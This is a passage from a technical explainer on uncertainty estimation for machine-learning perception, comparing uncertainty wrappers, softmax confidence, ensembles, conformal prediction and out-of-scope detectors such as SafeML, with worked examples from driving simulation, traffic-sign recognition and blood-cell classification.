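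Gerber and colleagues (2022) compared these methods on images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulated car drove through a town and recorded people crossing the road up to 25 metres ahead. They ran YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on the images without tuning it for the task. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the pedestrian's true box was at least 25% of the boxes' combined area.

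They grew the trees on 1,204,119 cases with evenly varied weather. They used 402,040 cases for calibration, at 99.99% confidence, and 400,884 for evaluation. Both of these sets used weather drawn from ten years of German records, and they shared no images from the same simulated sequence.

| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.12176 | 0.12109 | 0.00066 | 0.0000007 |
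| Random forest | 0.11908 | 0.00646 | 0.11261 | 0.05918 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.13568 | 0.01252 | 0.12316 | 0.07617 |
| Fuzzy random forest | 0.13799 | 0.00407 | 0.13393 | 0.08611 |
| Soft decision tree | 0.16239 | 0.00001 | 0.16238 | 0.10664 |
| Averaged soft trees | 0.16279 | 0.00001 | 0.16277 | 0.10751 |

The variance was 0.20284 for every method, which corresponds to an error rate of about 28%. This detector would be much too weak for a real car, but it made many errors for the methods to predict. The plain tree's score was 40% lower than a constant estimate's. The random forest improved on the plain tree by another 2%, and the soft trees were about a third worse than the plain tree.

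### Are the softer methods really less reliable?

Gerber and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that the softer methods are much less reliable than the plain tree and tend towards overconfidence. The figures do not support this, because the three-part formula requires groups of outputs with the same estimate. A plain tree creates such groups because it can give only as many different estimates as it has leaves, whereas a soft tree can give almost every pedestrian a different estimate.

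If each output forms its own group, the group's observed error rate is either 0 or 1. Then *e*₍g₎(1 − *e*₍g₎) is always zero, so unspecificity is zero and the whole Brier score counts as unreliability, however good the estimates are.

The effect can be large. A constant estimate of 28% matches the average error rate, so its unreliability is zero. Adding a different tiny amount, around a millionth, to each estimate makes no practical difference, but it raises the unreliability calculated by the formula to 0.20. About 0.145 of that counts as overconfidence, because each missed pedestrian now forms its own group, with an error rate of 100% and an estimate of 28%.

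Gerber and colleagues do not describe any rounding or grouping of the estimates, and their results look like those of ungrouped values. The soft trees' unspecificity of 0.00001 is much more likely to result from nearly every estimate being unique than from the trees separating missed pedestrians from detected ones almost perfectly, using little more than weather, distance and visibility. The random forest and the fuzzy trees produce fewer distinct values than the soft trees but many more than a plain tree, which would explain why their unspecificity lies in between.

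A fair comparison would sort each method's estimates into groups of similar values, for example 20, and compare the average estimate with the observed error rate in each group. The softer methods might still be overconfident. The total Brier scores do not depend on grouping, so the random forest's small lead and the soft trees' poor result remain valid. The plain tree's low unreliability also remains valid, because the tree itself produces the groups. An unreliability of 0.00066 corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.6 percentage points, almost all of it on the cautious side.

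A better reason to prefer the plain tree for safety is that its bound comes from counting errors in a defined group of cases. A fuzzy tree's 27% is a weighted average of numbers from three groups, and nobody has counted the errors among pedestrians who belong half to one group and a quarter each to two others. Developers could regain a guarantee by dividing the fuzzy tree's estimates into a few ranges, counting the errors in each range on fresh data and reporting a bound for each. This would bring back some hard boundaries, though they could lie where the estimates on either side differ little.

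### Blood cells

The medical study by Jöckel and colleagues tested the wrapper on models with far fewer errors. A flow cytometer sends blood cells past a laser one at a time and measures their fluorescence, and small neural networks classify each cell, for example as a lymphocyte (a type of white blood cell) or a natural killer cell (a subtype of lymphocyte). The researchers had about 65,000 measurements from each of 100 donors. They used 33 donors to grow the trees, 33 for calibration at 99% confidence and 34 for testing.

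For lymphocytes, a constant estimate would have scored 0.00468, while a basic wrapper using only the fluorescence values scored 0.00311. Adding the network's output and the density of neighbouring cells lowered this to 0.00255. For natural killer cells, the constant estimate would have scored 0.00656, while the basic wrapper scored 0.00511 and the best version 0.00429. More quality factors did not always help. Adding each cell's percentile rank to a wrapper for natural killer cells raised the score from 0.00486 to 0.00588.

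The result for B cells, another subtype, is almost too good. The basic wrapper cut the score from 0.00182 to 0.00011, with an unspecificity of 0.00010. The average wrong answer therefore lay in a group where the network was wrong more than 90% of the time. Developers who find such a group can remove most of the errors by reversing the network's answer there. The tree probably did so well because laboratory staff had produced the correct labels by drawing lines on plots of the same fluorescence values that it received, so it could largely rediscover the lines. The published table contains mistakes, however, as the parts of the T-cell scores do not add up to the totals.

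The study also shows how an expert might use the estimates. The researchers compared the range for each donor's cell count with the true count and examined three samples more closely. In one, the wide range pointed to cells that staff had mislabelled and the network had classified correctly. In another, two cell populations overlapped, and only a new blood sample or different fluorescent markers could separate them. In the third, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true count.

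Jöckel and colleagues suspect that this last failure arose because cells from the same donor are no more independent than repeated pictures of one traffic sign. The calibration set contains 2,294,156 measurements but only 33 people. If each person counted as one independent case, 33 cases without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 13%, at 99% confidence. The minimum group size of 200 cells for lymphocytes and 50 for the subtypes does not solve this problem, since all 50 cells could come from one donor. A minimum number of donors per group would be a better rule. Adding up bounds for single cells also limits only the expected number of errors, and the actual number in one person's blood can be higher.

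### Series of images

Most published wrappers are for cars. Fraunhofer IESE's undated *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes how the institute applied the wrapper to an existing component of IAV, an automotive engineering company, but gives no error rates. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* gives detailed results for a car that takes ten successive images of the same traffic sign.

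On single images, the recogniser was wrong 7.89% of the time. The wrapper's Brier score was 0.0661, against 0.0726 for a constant estimate, so rain, darkness, dirt and the other quality factors explained only about a tenth of the variance. The researchers then identified the sign by a vote over the recogniser's answers so far, which reduced the average error rate to 5.57%, and gave the tree new quality factors from the series. The most useful were the share of earlier answers that agreed with the vote and the summed certainty of those answers. The Brier score fell to 0.0356, and the tree explained about a third of the remaining variance. Agreement between successive answers evidently contained information about errors that the original quality factors did not.

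For 65.9% of the test cases, the new wrapper gave its lowest uncertainty estimate, an upper bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. With tens of thousands of independent calibration cases in that group, the margin for sampling error would be only about 0.1 percentage points. But the whole calibration set contains just 392 physical signs, each shown under 28 simulated combinations of weather and other defects, with ten images per combination. If the model got either all or none of a sign's images right, even a perfect result on 392 signs would support no bound lower than 1.7%. The same sign can be easy to recognize in sunshine and hard in fog, so the appropriate bound probably lies between 0.72% and 1.7%. Developers could narrow this range by measuring how strongly errors cluster by sign.

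## Choosing between a separate estimator, the model's own confidence and conformal prediction

Most image classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. If a recogniser reports a 50 km/h sign with a score of 0.87, its developers could take the remaining 0.13 as the probability of a mistake and skip the wrapper. Gerber and colleagues call this *in-model* estimation, because one model supplies both the answer and its uncertainty, and they call the wrapper an *outside-model* method. Researchers have studied in-model estimation far more than outside-model estimation. A third option, conformal prediction, replaces the single answer with a set of labels that includes the correct label at a chosen average rate.

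### How a model produces its own confidence

A classification network first computes a raw score *z* for every label. The *softmax* function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*), summed over all labels *j*.

If the raw scores for a 50, an 80 and a 30 km/h sign are 4, 2 and 0, the softmax scores are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Answers with a score of 87% are not necessarily right 87% of the time. Developers can check this by grouping answers with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

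The simplest fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all raw scores by a constant that developers choose on held-out images. Dividing by 2 changes the scores above to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But the same constant applies to every image, so if most of the held-out images were sunny, the scores may still be much too high in fog.

Other methods compare several predictions for the same image. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a *deep ensemble* as a set of independently trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, and each prediction uses weights newly drawn from these distributions. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs a single network several times, switching off random parts of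 it on each run. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, adds ensemble approximations that take less computation and methods that need only one run.

Several predictions can show why an answer is uncertain. Suppose two networks each give a blurred sign a 50% chance of being a 50 and a 50% chance of being an 80. For another sign, one network is certain of a 50 and the other is certain of an 80. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so softmax averages alone cannot distinguish them. A common formula splits the uncertainty, measured as entropy, into two parts:

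entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

The total is 1 bit for both signs. For the blurred sign, it is all average entropy, which researchers read as aleatoric uncertainty, and for the other, it is all disagreement, which they read as epistemic. However, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) found incoherencies in these measures and questioned whether total uncertainty is the sum of the two kinds. *JUCAL* (2026), which its developers call preliminary, keeps the distinction and recalibrates both parts of an ensemble's uncertainty together.

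Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, observe that most methods that output uncertainty directly, such as softmax scores, target noise in the data, while dropout and ensembles approximate the uncertainty that comes from too little training data. In terms of the three sources, the methods compare roughly like this:

| Method | Model fit | Input quality | Scope compliance |
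|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Signs that look alike to the network | Defects that weaken the visible features | Unreliable |
| Ensemble or dropout | Also gaps in the training data | Much the same | Only if the predictions happen to disagree |
| Wrapper | Average error rate within each group | Conditions on the developers' list | Limits the car can check, such as position |

### What separation adds and what it loses

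Suppose it rains equally often at 50 and 80 speed-limit signs. A rain sensor then doesn't help to tell the signs apart (P(sign | rain) = P(sign)), but it does help to predict errors (P(error | rain) > P(error)). A network trained to recognise signs therefore makes little use of the sensor, whereas a wrapper can use its reading to predict errors. Similarly, a measure of blur helps to predict errors but doesn't make the digits easier to read.

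This argument is not conclusive, because the usual training objective penalises confident mistakes, so a network could in principle learn to give lower scores to wet images. But after training, a large network often makes very few mistakes on its training images, wet or dry, and those images then contain little information about where it will fail on new ones. The wrapper's bounds come from new images, on which the network makes mistakes at its normal rate.

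The wrapper's weakness is that it only accounts for the quality factors on its list. A branch might half hide a stop sign on a dry day when the lens is clean. If branches weren't on the list, the wrapper in the earlier example would report its best bound, 0.20%. The network's scores might still be split between two labels, which would be a clear warning even though nobody had anticipated branches.

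Developers can give the softmax score to the decision tree as one more factor and keep the statistical guarantee, because the guarantee comes from counting errors on fresh, representative data, whatever the source of the factors. For example, the group with little rain and a clean lens had 16 misses in 16,000 approaches. Suppose the recogniser's score was at least 0.9 on 15,500 of these, with 4 misses, and lower on the other 500, with 12 misses. The upper bounds at 99.9% confidence are then about 0.10% and 5.3%, compared with 0.20% for the whole group. The developers have to choose the 0.9 threshold on data not used to calculate these bounds. Signals from the recogniser were also the most useful factors in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*.

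Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles in 2021. They also examined how useful each was under the imperfect conditions of real projects, such as limited training data. Gerber and colleagues report, without giving figures, that Jöckel and Kläs concluded wrappers were especially beneficial under those conditions. This is plausible because networks trained on the same small dataset share its gaps and may agree on a wrong answer, whereas a wrapper can measure the resulting error rate, though it does not correct the network.

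However, Jöckel and Kläs helped develop the wrapper and co-wrote the summary. The amount of data also matters. A wrapper needs labelled images to build and calibrate its tree, and a team without a wrapper could use those images to train or recalibrate the ensemble. Only a comparison that gives both methods the same total number of labelled images can show which uses them better.

### What happens to confidence when conditions change

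A network's confidence can increase as its input becomes less familiar. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network is a patchwork of linear functions, and the outermost patches extend indefinitely beyond the training data. Suppose that, at a distance *t* along some direction, the raw score for one label is 2*t* and for the other *t*. The softmax score of the first label is

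1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)),

which is 73% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. *Know your limits* (2021) proves that common confidence measures for such classifiers cannot reliably identify inputs from outside the training distribution, because the network carries its level of confidence over into regions where it has seen no data.

Sampling several predictions does not always help. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) shows on a two-dimensional toy example that neither Bayesian networks nor Monte Carlo dropout gave high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Those inputs did get high uncertainty from Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Deep ensembles did better in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), which studies models that predict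 turbulent flow. Outside the training region, the exact Gaussian process was the most accurate, but the ensemble scored better on a measure that penalises wrong uncertainty estimates. However, that task is numerical and has few inputs, so the results may not apply to photographs.

The evidence from driving is mixed. *Defensive Perception* (2023) cites earlier work in which confidence did not drop when conditions changed. A student project funded by the Austrian programme netidee added several uncertainty estimation methods to YOLO11n, a small, fast object detector, and tested them on driving datasets. In netidee's *Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches* (2025), ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential learning did not beat the detector's own confidence. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* reports that these methods gave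 worse estimates and ran at lower frame rates when the test images came from a different setting than the training images, and it recommends keeping the base detector. These results come from one project and one very small network, so they do not settle the matter. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) found that ensembles beat single models at detecting unfamiliar inputs in traffic sign classification.

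Results from different methods are also hard to compare. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) notes that researchers measure uncertainty differently for each method, for example by mutual information in Bayesian models and by variance in ensembles. One method may therefore look better than another partly because of how its uncertainty was measured.

Recalibration offers limited protection, since a constant fitted on images taken in Germany in summer is only known to suit such images. The wrapper's bounds have the same limitation, but the wrapper can also check the car's position, which helps at a border even if the images look familiar. A team can combine any of these methods with a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

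### Conformal prediction: a set of labels instead of a score

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to turn any score, good or bad, into a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the most widely used version. Suppose developers want the set to contain the right label 99% of the time and have 499 labelled images not used for training.

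They first run the recogniser on these images and calculate for each one

*s* = 1 − softmax score of the right label.

A high *s* means the recogniser gave the right label a low score. They then sort the 499 values and take the 495th smallest, because (499 + 1) × 0.99 = 495. If that value is 0.93, the set for a new image includes every label with a softmax score of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

For a clear image with scores of 0.88 for a 50 sign, 0.06 for an 80 and 0.04 for a 30, the set contains only the 50. For a blurred image with scores of 0.48 for an 80, 0.31 for a 50, 0.15 for a 30 and 0.04 for a 60, the set contains the 80, the 50 and the 30.

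If the new image and the 499 others are independent draws from the same population, the new image's *s* is equally likely to take any of the 500 positions in the combined order. The guarantee follows because *s* then has at least a 495 in 500 chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds even if the softmax scores are badly calibrated, but poor scores make the sets larger. If the scores were random noise, the sets would be large random collections of labels.

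### Average coverage and bounds per group

The share of cases in which the set contains the right label is called *coverage*. The conformal guarantee concerns average coverage, and a good average can hide a poor result in bad weather. If 90% of images are easy and their sets contain the right label 99.8% of the time, coverage on the difficult 10% can be as low as 91.8%, since

0.9 × 99.8% + 0.1 × 91.8% = 99.0%.

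On difficult images, about one set in twelve would then lack the right label. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score above tends to cover difficult subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. They describe an alternative that adds labels from the most to the least likely until their combined score reaches a calibrated threshold. This usually adapts better to difficult images, but it still guarantees only average coverage. Developers who need a given coverage on wet nights can calibrate a separate threshold on images from those nights, much as the wrapper counts errors separately in each group.

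Even when overall coverage is 99%, sets with only one label can be wrong more than 1% of the time. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 images get several labels and 100 get only one, and that all ten sets that miss the correct label are among those 100. Overall coverage is 99%, but one in ten of the single-label sets is wrong. If a car acts only on single-label sets, its designers need to know the error rate for those sets.

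Conformal prediction fixes the error rate in advance and varies the number of labels it returns. The wrapper instead keeps the recogniser's single answer and gives an error bound that varies from group to group.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, compared the two approaches and an in-model baseline. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, which is unsurprising because, as the researchers note, conformal prediction was not designed for this task. For label sets, a combination of the wrapper and conformal prediction did better than the other approaches at adapting the sets to difficult cases and at maintaining coverage in different conditions. This suggests that quality factors such as rain can help even a team that wants label sets. But this comparison, like the one from 2021, comes from the wrapper's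 developers, and an independent replication would carry more weight.

### Small calibration sets

The conformal guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, but they have only one. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest value of *s*. If the values have no ties, the coverage of the resulting prediction sets follows a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. There is a 46% chance that the coverage is below 90% and a 6% chance that it is below 85%. With 9,999 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

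Separate thresholds for separate conditions make the problem worse, because each relies on only a small part of the data. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (December 2025), encountered this problem in engineering, where simulations are expensive and a learned model may have to predict stresses all over an aircraft with very few data for any one region. They proposed a guarantee about the coverage of the single predictor that the engineers have actually built, and published software for it. The guarantee remains informative for small datasets and approaches the usual one for large datasets.

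By the binomial formula, developers with 99 images would have to use the 95th smallest value of *s* instead of the 90th to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%. This raises the threshold, so the sets tend to contain more labels. With fewer than 29 images, even the highest value of *s* does not give that confidence. The zero-failure rule for testing gives the same minimum, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

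Conformal prediction can seem to need very little data. It can set a 99% threshold from as few as 99 images, while a wrapper needs 688 failure-free cases to bound a group's error rate at 1% with 99.9% confidence. The wrapper needs more partly because its figure includes protection against an unlucky calibration set, which the ordinary conformal figure does not. Repeated pictures of the same sign weaken both guarantees.

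### Matching the method to the situation

Sicking and colleagues recommend stating the requirements before choosing a method. One of their examples is a factory that inspects as many products as possible automatically, but lets fewer than one defective product in 10,000 leave the plant. The factory needs a score that sorts products by risk, so that people can inspect the doubtful ones, and a test on fresh products that bounds the number of missed defects. A recalibrated softmax score may be enough for the sorting.

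The choice often depends on how much access the user has to the model. A carmaker that buys a recogniser from a supplier and sees only its answers cannot train an ensemble or rescale the scores, so the wrapper is the only option. If the supplier also provides the scores, the carmaker can use them as inputs to the wrapper's decision tree or for conformal prediction.

A wrapper is also the better choice when engineers must explain an estimate to an assessor. They can trace a bound of 10% to 15 misses in 300 approaches in rain and darkness, but they can't trace a softmax score of 0.62 in this way. This advantage shrinks if the tree relies heavily on the softmax score. Where people make the final decision, a short list of possible answers may be more useful than a percentage. For instance, a doctor given two possible diagnoses can order a test that distinguishes between them.

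With few labelled images, a wrapper can support only a few groups. An ensemble can run without a calibration set, but its estimates are then unchecked. Gerber and colleagues note that neither ensembles nor Bayesian networks generally offer statistical guarantees. If the car's computer is fast enough, a team could run an ensemble and use the disagreement among its members as a factor in a small tree.

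Running five networks on each image takes about five times as much computing as running one, while a tree or a conformal threshold needs only a few comparisons. A wrapper can still be slow if it needs a second neural network to detect rain. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* describes a way to avoid the extra computing of an ensemble when a car tracks a sign over several images. The method runs a different network on each successive image and combines the answers, and it kept the benefits of the ensemble in the paper's tests. All the networks still have to fit in memory, and the method only helps if the car sees the sign more than once.

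## Detecting use outside the intended scope

The error bounds of a wrapper or a conformal predictor hold only while the recogniser works in the population its developers tested. Two parts of the wrapper check this, which Gerber and colleagues call the *scope model* and the *scope compliance model*. The scope model turns sensor signals into scope factors, such as the car's position, and the scope compliance model uses these to estimate how likely the car is to be outside the scope. Developers can base that estimate on stated limits, how unusual a single input looks, or how a series of recent inputs compares with reference data.

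### Checking stated limits

A boundary check compares each scope factor with the limits in the specification. If *sⱼ* is the current value of factor *j*, and *lⱼ* and *uⱼ* are its limits, the car is within the scope as long as

*lⱼ* ≤ *sⱼ* ≤ *uⱼ* for every factor *j*.

For location, the limits are a border on a map. For a part number, they are a list of permitted values.

Near a limit of the intended scope, measurement error means that a check can give only a probability of being outside, not a definite yes or no. Suppose GPS puts a car *d* metres inside a straight stretch of the German border, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The probability that the car is actually outside is 1 − Φ(*d*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 8 metres, this is 11% at a distance of 10 metres and less than one in a million at 40 metres. If several factors are uncertain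 at once, the sum of their individual probabilities of being out of bounds is an upper limit on the probability that at least one is.

Before they release the car, when no GPS readings exist yet, developers also need to estimate the share of the whole fleet's use that will fall outside the intended scope. Kläs and colleagues suggest basing this estimate on records of how people have used similar systems and on expert judgement. A carmaker might estimate, for instance, that its German customers will meet 0.3% of their stop signs abroad.

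Boundary checks need few resources, are easy to explain, and can detect use outside the intended scope from the first image after the car crosses a border. But they cover only the limits that someone wrote down and that the car can measure. For example, a car with a valid position, date and part number passes every check even when it encounters a stop sign of a new design.

### Scoring how unusual one input is

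Kläs recommends novelty detection for limits that nobody considered at design time. A novelty detector, also called an *out-of-distribution detector*, scores each input by how far it lies from the data the developers collected.

One common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. The developers run the network on reference images and record its *features*, the numbers in one of its last layers. They calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features, which describes how much each one varies and how they vary together. For a new image with features *f*, the distance *d* is given by

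*d*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ).

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An image with the values (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, while one with the values (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. Neither value is rare on its own, but in the reference data a value of 2 for one feature almost never occurs together with −2 for the other. Developers usually calculate a separate mean for each class of sign and use the distance to the nearest one. They then use fresh images from within the scope to choose a threshold, for example one that 1% of those images exceed.

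The detector's score depends on what the network has learned to represent. If the network has learned to ignore a difference, images that differ only in that respect have the same features and therefore the same score. In other cases, the difference isn't visible in the image. A British 50 sign has the same red ring and black digits as a German one, but it means 50 miles per hour, about 80 km/h. A detector that uses only the image of the sign cannot detect this difference, but a GPS check can detect that the vehicle is in Britain.

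False alarms are the other difficulty, because most driving takes place within the scope. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images come from outside it and that the detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It raises 95 justified alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is justified. Researchers often summarise a detector by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. The AUC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUC is excellent.

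A detector that flags pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar may not detect snow, so it is sensible to test detectors on several kinds of unfamiliar input. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) uses five kinds of out-of-distribution data.

### Comparing a window of recent inputs

Some changes are too small to see in one image but clear in a series. For example, fifty slightly dark images in a row may mean that the camera is failing. SafeML, a family of methods from the University of Hull and Fraunhofer IESE, compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced it for classifiers in general and tested it mainly on network security.

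The comparison uses the *empirical distribution function* *F*(*x*), the share of a dataset's values that are at most *x*. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between the functions for the reference data and the window:

*D* = max |*F*ref(*x*) − *F*win(*x*)|.

If 30% of the reference images have a brightness below 40, but 35 of the 50 images in the window do, the gap at 40 is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If no other value of *x* gives a larger gap, *D* is 0.4. The *Wasserstein distance* is the area between the two functions:

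*W* = ∫ |*F*ref(*x*) − *F*win(*x*)| d*x*.

*W* also reflects how far the values have moved. Suppose the window matches the reference data except that a tenth of its images have jumped from a brightness of 50 to 60. Then *W* is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If they jump to 250 instead, *W* is 0.1 × 200 = 20, but *D* is at most 0.1 in both cases.

A small window produces large distances by chance. If the images are independent and the reference set is large, a window of *n* images from within the scope has a distance above *D* = 1.36/√*n* about 5% of the time. The table applies this formula to the window sizes in four SafeML papers, for a camera that takes 30 images a second in a car at 50 km/h. The window of 1,500 comes from the network security test and is included only for comparison.

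| Images in window | Time to fill | Distance driven | *D* exceeded by chance in 5% of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 s | 7 m | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1.7 s | 23 m | 0.19 |
| 120 | 4 s | 56 m | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 50 s | 694 m | 0.035 |

A false alarm rate of 5% of windows is far too high for a car. With one check every four seconds, the driver would get 45 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one every 100 hours would require raising the threshold of the 120-image version from 0.12 to about 0.22, and the monitor would then miss smaller changes.

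The window of 120 frames comes from *Keep your Distance*, in which Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) looked for a systematic way to choose both the window and the threshold. They trained models to recognise three driving styles (safe, moderate and dangerous) in the CARLA simulator. A power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, showed that they needed at most 91 samples. They added a margin of 30% and arrived at 120 frames, or four seconds.

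They first set the threshold at the distance between the wrongly classified data and the training data, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. Each step removed some false alarms and some correct alarms. They found suitable settings for the moderate driving style with every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov, but the trade-off was much worse for the dangerous style. The test was also lenient, since every answer in a "bad" window was wrong and 80% of the answers in a "good" window were right. A window with half its answers wrong counted as neither.

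A sliding window gives a result after every image, but just after a sudden change, most of the images in the window are still old. One second after a car crosses a border, 30 of the 120 images are new, so *D* can have changed by at most 0.25. Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* that buffering may be too slow for a sudden shift when time is critical. A longer window can also hide rare inputs. In the original security test, one type of attack had too few samples to produce a meaningful distance in a window of 1,500.

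Successive images from a car are not independent. At 30 images per sign, a window of 50 images covers about two signs. If both are 50 km/h signs, the window will look very different from a reference set with 43 classes, even on an ordinary German road. Comparing each image only with reference data for its predicted class reduces this problem, but a few signs in similar light are still a poor sample of their class.

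### From a distance to an estimated error rate

*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) fits a curve from distance to error rate, because a distance of 0.4 does not by itself show how often the car's recogniser is wrong. The paper calls the result SCUE, after its title.

They first applied artificial fog and frost to half of the test images from the German benchmark. To build batches with known error rates, they mixed images the recogniser got right with images it got wrong. For example, a batch of 50 with 15 right and 35 wrong has an error rate of 70%. They measured each batch's distance from the training data and fitted a quadratic to the results.

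Suppose the fitted curve is

*u*(*D*) = 4*D*² − 0.8*D* + 0.04 = 4(*D* − 0.1)²,

and the distances in the calibration batches ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. A window with *D* = 0.4 then gets an estimate of 4 × 0.3² = 36%, or about 18 wrong answers in 50. Below 0.1 the method sets the estimate to 0, and above 0.6 it sets it to 1.

The researchers compared features from the network's last layer rather than individual pixels, which gave a weaker signal. They condensed 100 of these features into 11 combinations that account for at least 85% of the variation, calculated a distance for each and averaged the distances. Averaging can hide a change in a single combination. If one distance rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the other ten stay at 0.1, the average rises only to 0.14. Separate comparisons also cannot detect a change in how features vary together, which the Mahalanobis distance is designed to capture.

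Fraunhofer IESE repeated the procedure with AlexNet and 1,500 batches of 50 images. The institute's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) gives the estimates for ten batches of German signs and ten batches of photographed house numbers. It also describes a second experiment, in which the institute took a person detector trained on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and applied it to street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

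| Data | Lowest estimate | Average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| House numbers | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| COCO photographs | 1% | 6% | 15% |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 43% | 44% | 47% |

The estimates completely separate the familiar data from the unfamiliar data, but they are less convincing as error rates. A traffic sign recogniser is wrong about every house number, so the estimate of 94% is close to the truth. But the person detector may detect people well in the Cityscapes images. Fraunhofer IESE published no error rate for the detector on those images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the estimate of 44% is right. A car that raised an alarm only when the estimate exceeded 50% would have accepted all ten Cityscapes batches.

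### Do the alarms coincide with errors?

The 2023 paper compared alarms with errors. It counted a batch as bad if more than half of the recogniser's answers were wrong, and rejected a batch if the estimate exceeded 50%. The test first used the two corruptions from calibration, then one of those and a new one, then two new ones.

| Corruptions in the test | Distance | Rejected | Wrongly rejected | Bad batches missed |
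|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog, as in calibration | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| | Wasserstein | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| | Wasserstein | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Motion blur and defocus | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| | Wasserstein | 16 | 8 | 0 |

With new corruptions, between about 40% and 65% of the rejections were false alarms. The curve was fitted to the recogniser's errors under fog and frost, and snow or blur can produce the same distance with fewer errors. The counts need some caution, because correct rejections and missed batches should add up to the same number of bad batches for both distance measures, but in the first test they add up to 12 for one and 9 for the other.

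Even so, the curve clearly improved on a fixed threshold. Farhad and colleagues report that, with the cut-off at 40%, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15. A fixed threshold on the same distance, retuned for these data, rejected nothing and missed 104. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the approach to quantum machine learning, still describes setting the threshold as a challenge.

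The theory behind SafeML does not guarantee that distance predicts error. Aslansefat and colleagues began with a different problem, in which a single threshold has to separate two equally common classes. If *D* is the distance between the classes, the lowest achievable error rate is (1 − *D*)/2, so a larger distance means fewer errors. They then replaced the two classes with training data and field data, and used *D* itself to approximate the classifier's probability of error. But *D* = 0.4 means only that a suitable threshold could distinguish field data from training data 70% of the time, not that the recogniser is any more or less able to read the signs.

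Their own results show that the estimate can be far too high. On a simple artificial dataset, a linear classifier was right 59% of the time on average, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimated accuracy of 77%, and another distance gave 99%. The estimates were much closer for classifiers that did well, but warnings are least needed for those.

Later tests with traffic signs made the task easier than it is on the road. In the study of vehicle software by Aslansefat and colleagues, the recogniser misread 15 of 450 images of a 60 km/h sign, and the researchers compared those 15 as a group with training images. Misread images cannot be grouped this way while a car is driving, because the correct answers are not available. The researchers also tested each of the 2,700 colour values in a 30 × 30 image separately and kept differences with a p-value below 0.05. About 135 values would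 pass that test by chance even if nothing had changed.

Farhad and colleagues found in 2022 that a threshold could completely separate right from wrong answers on traffic signs. They had left one class of sign out of training to produce more mistakes, and most of the wrong answers came from that class. The result shows that the method can detect an unknown sign, but it was largely untested on errors with known signs.

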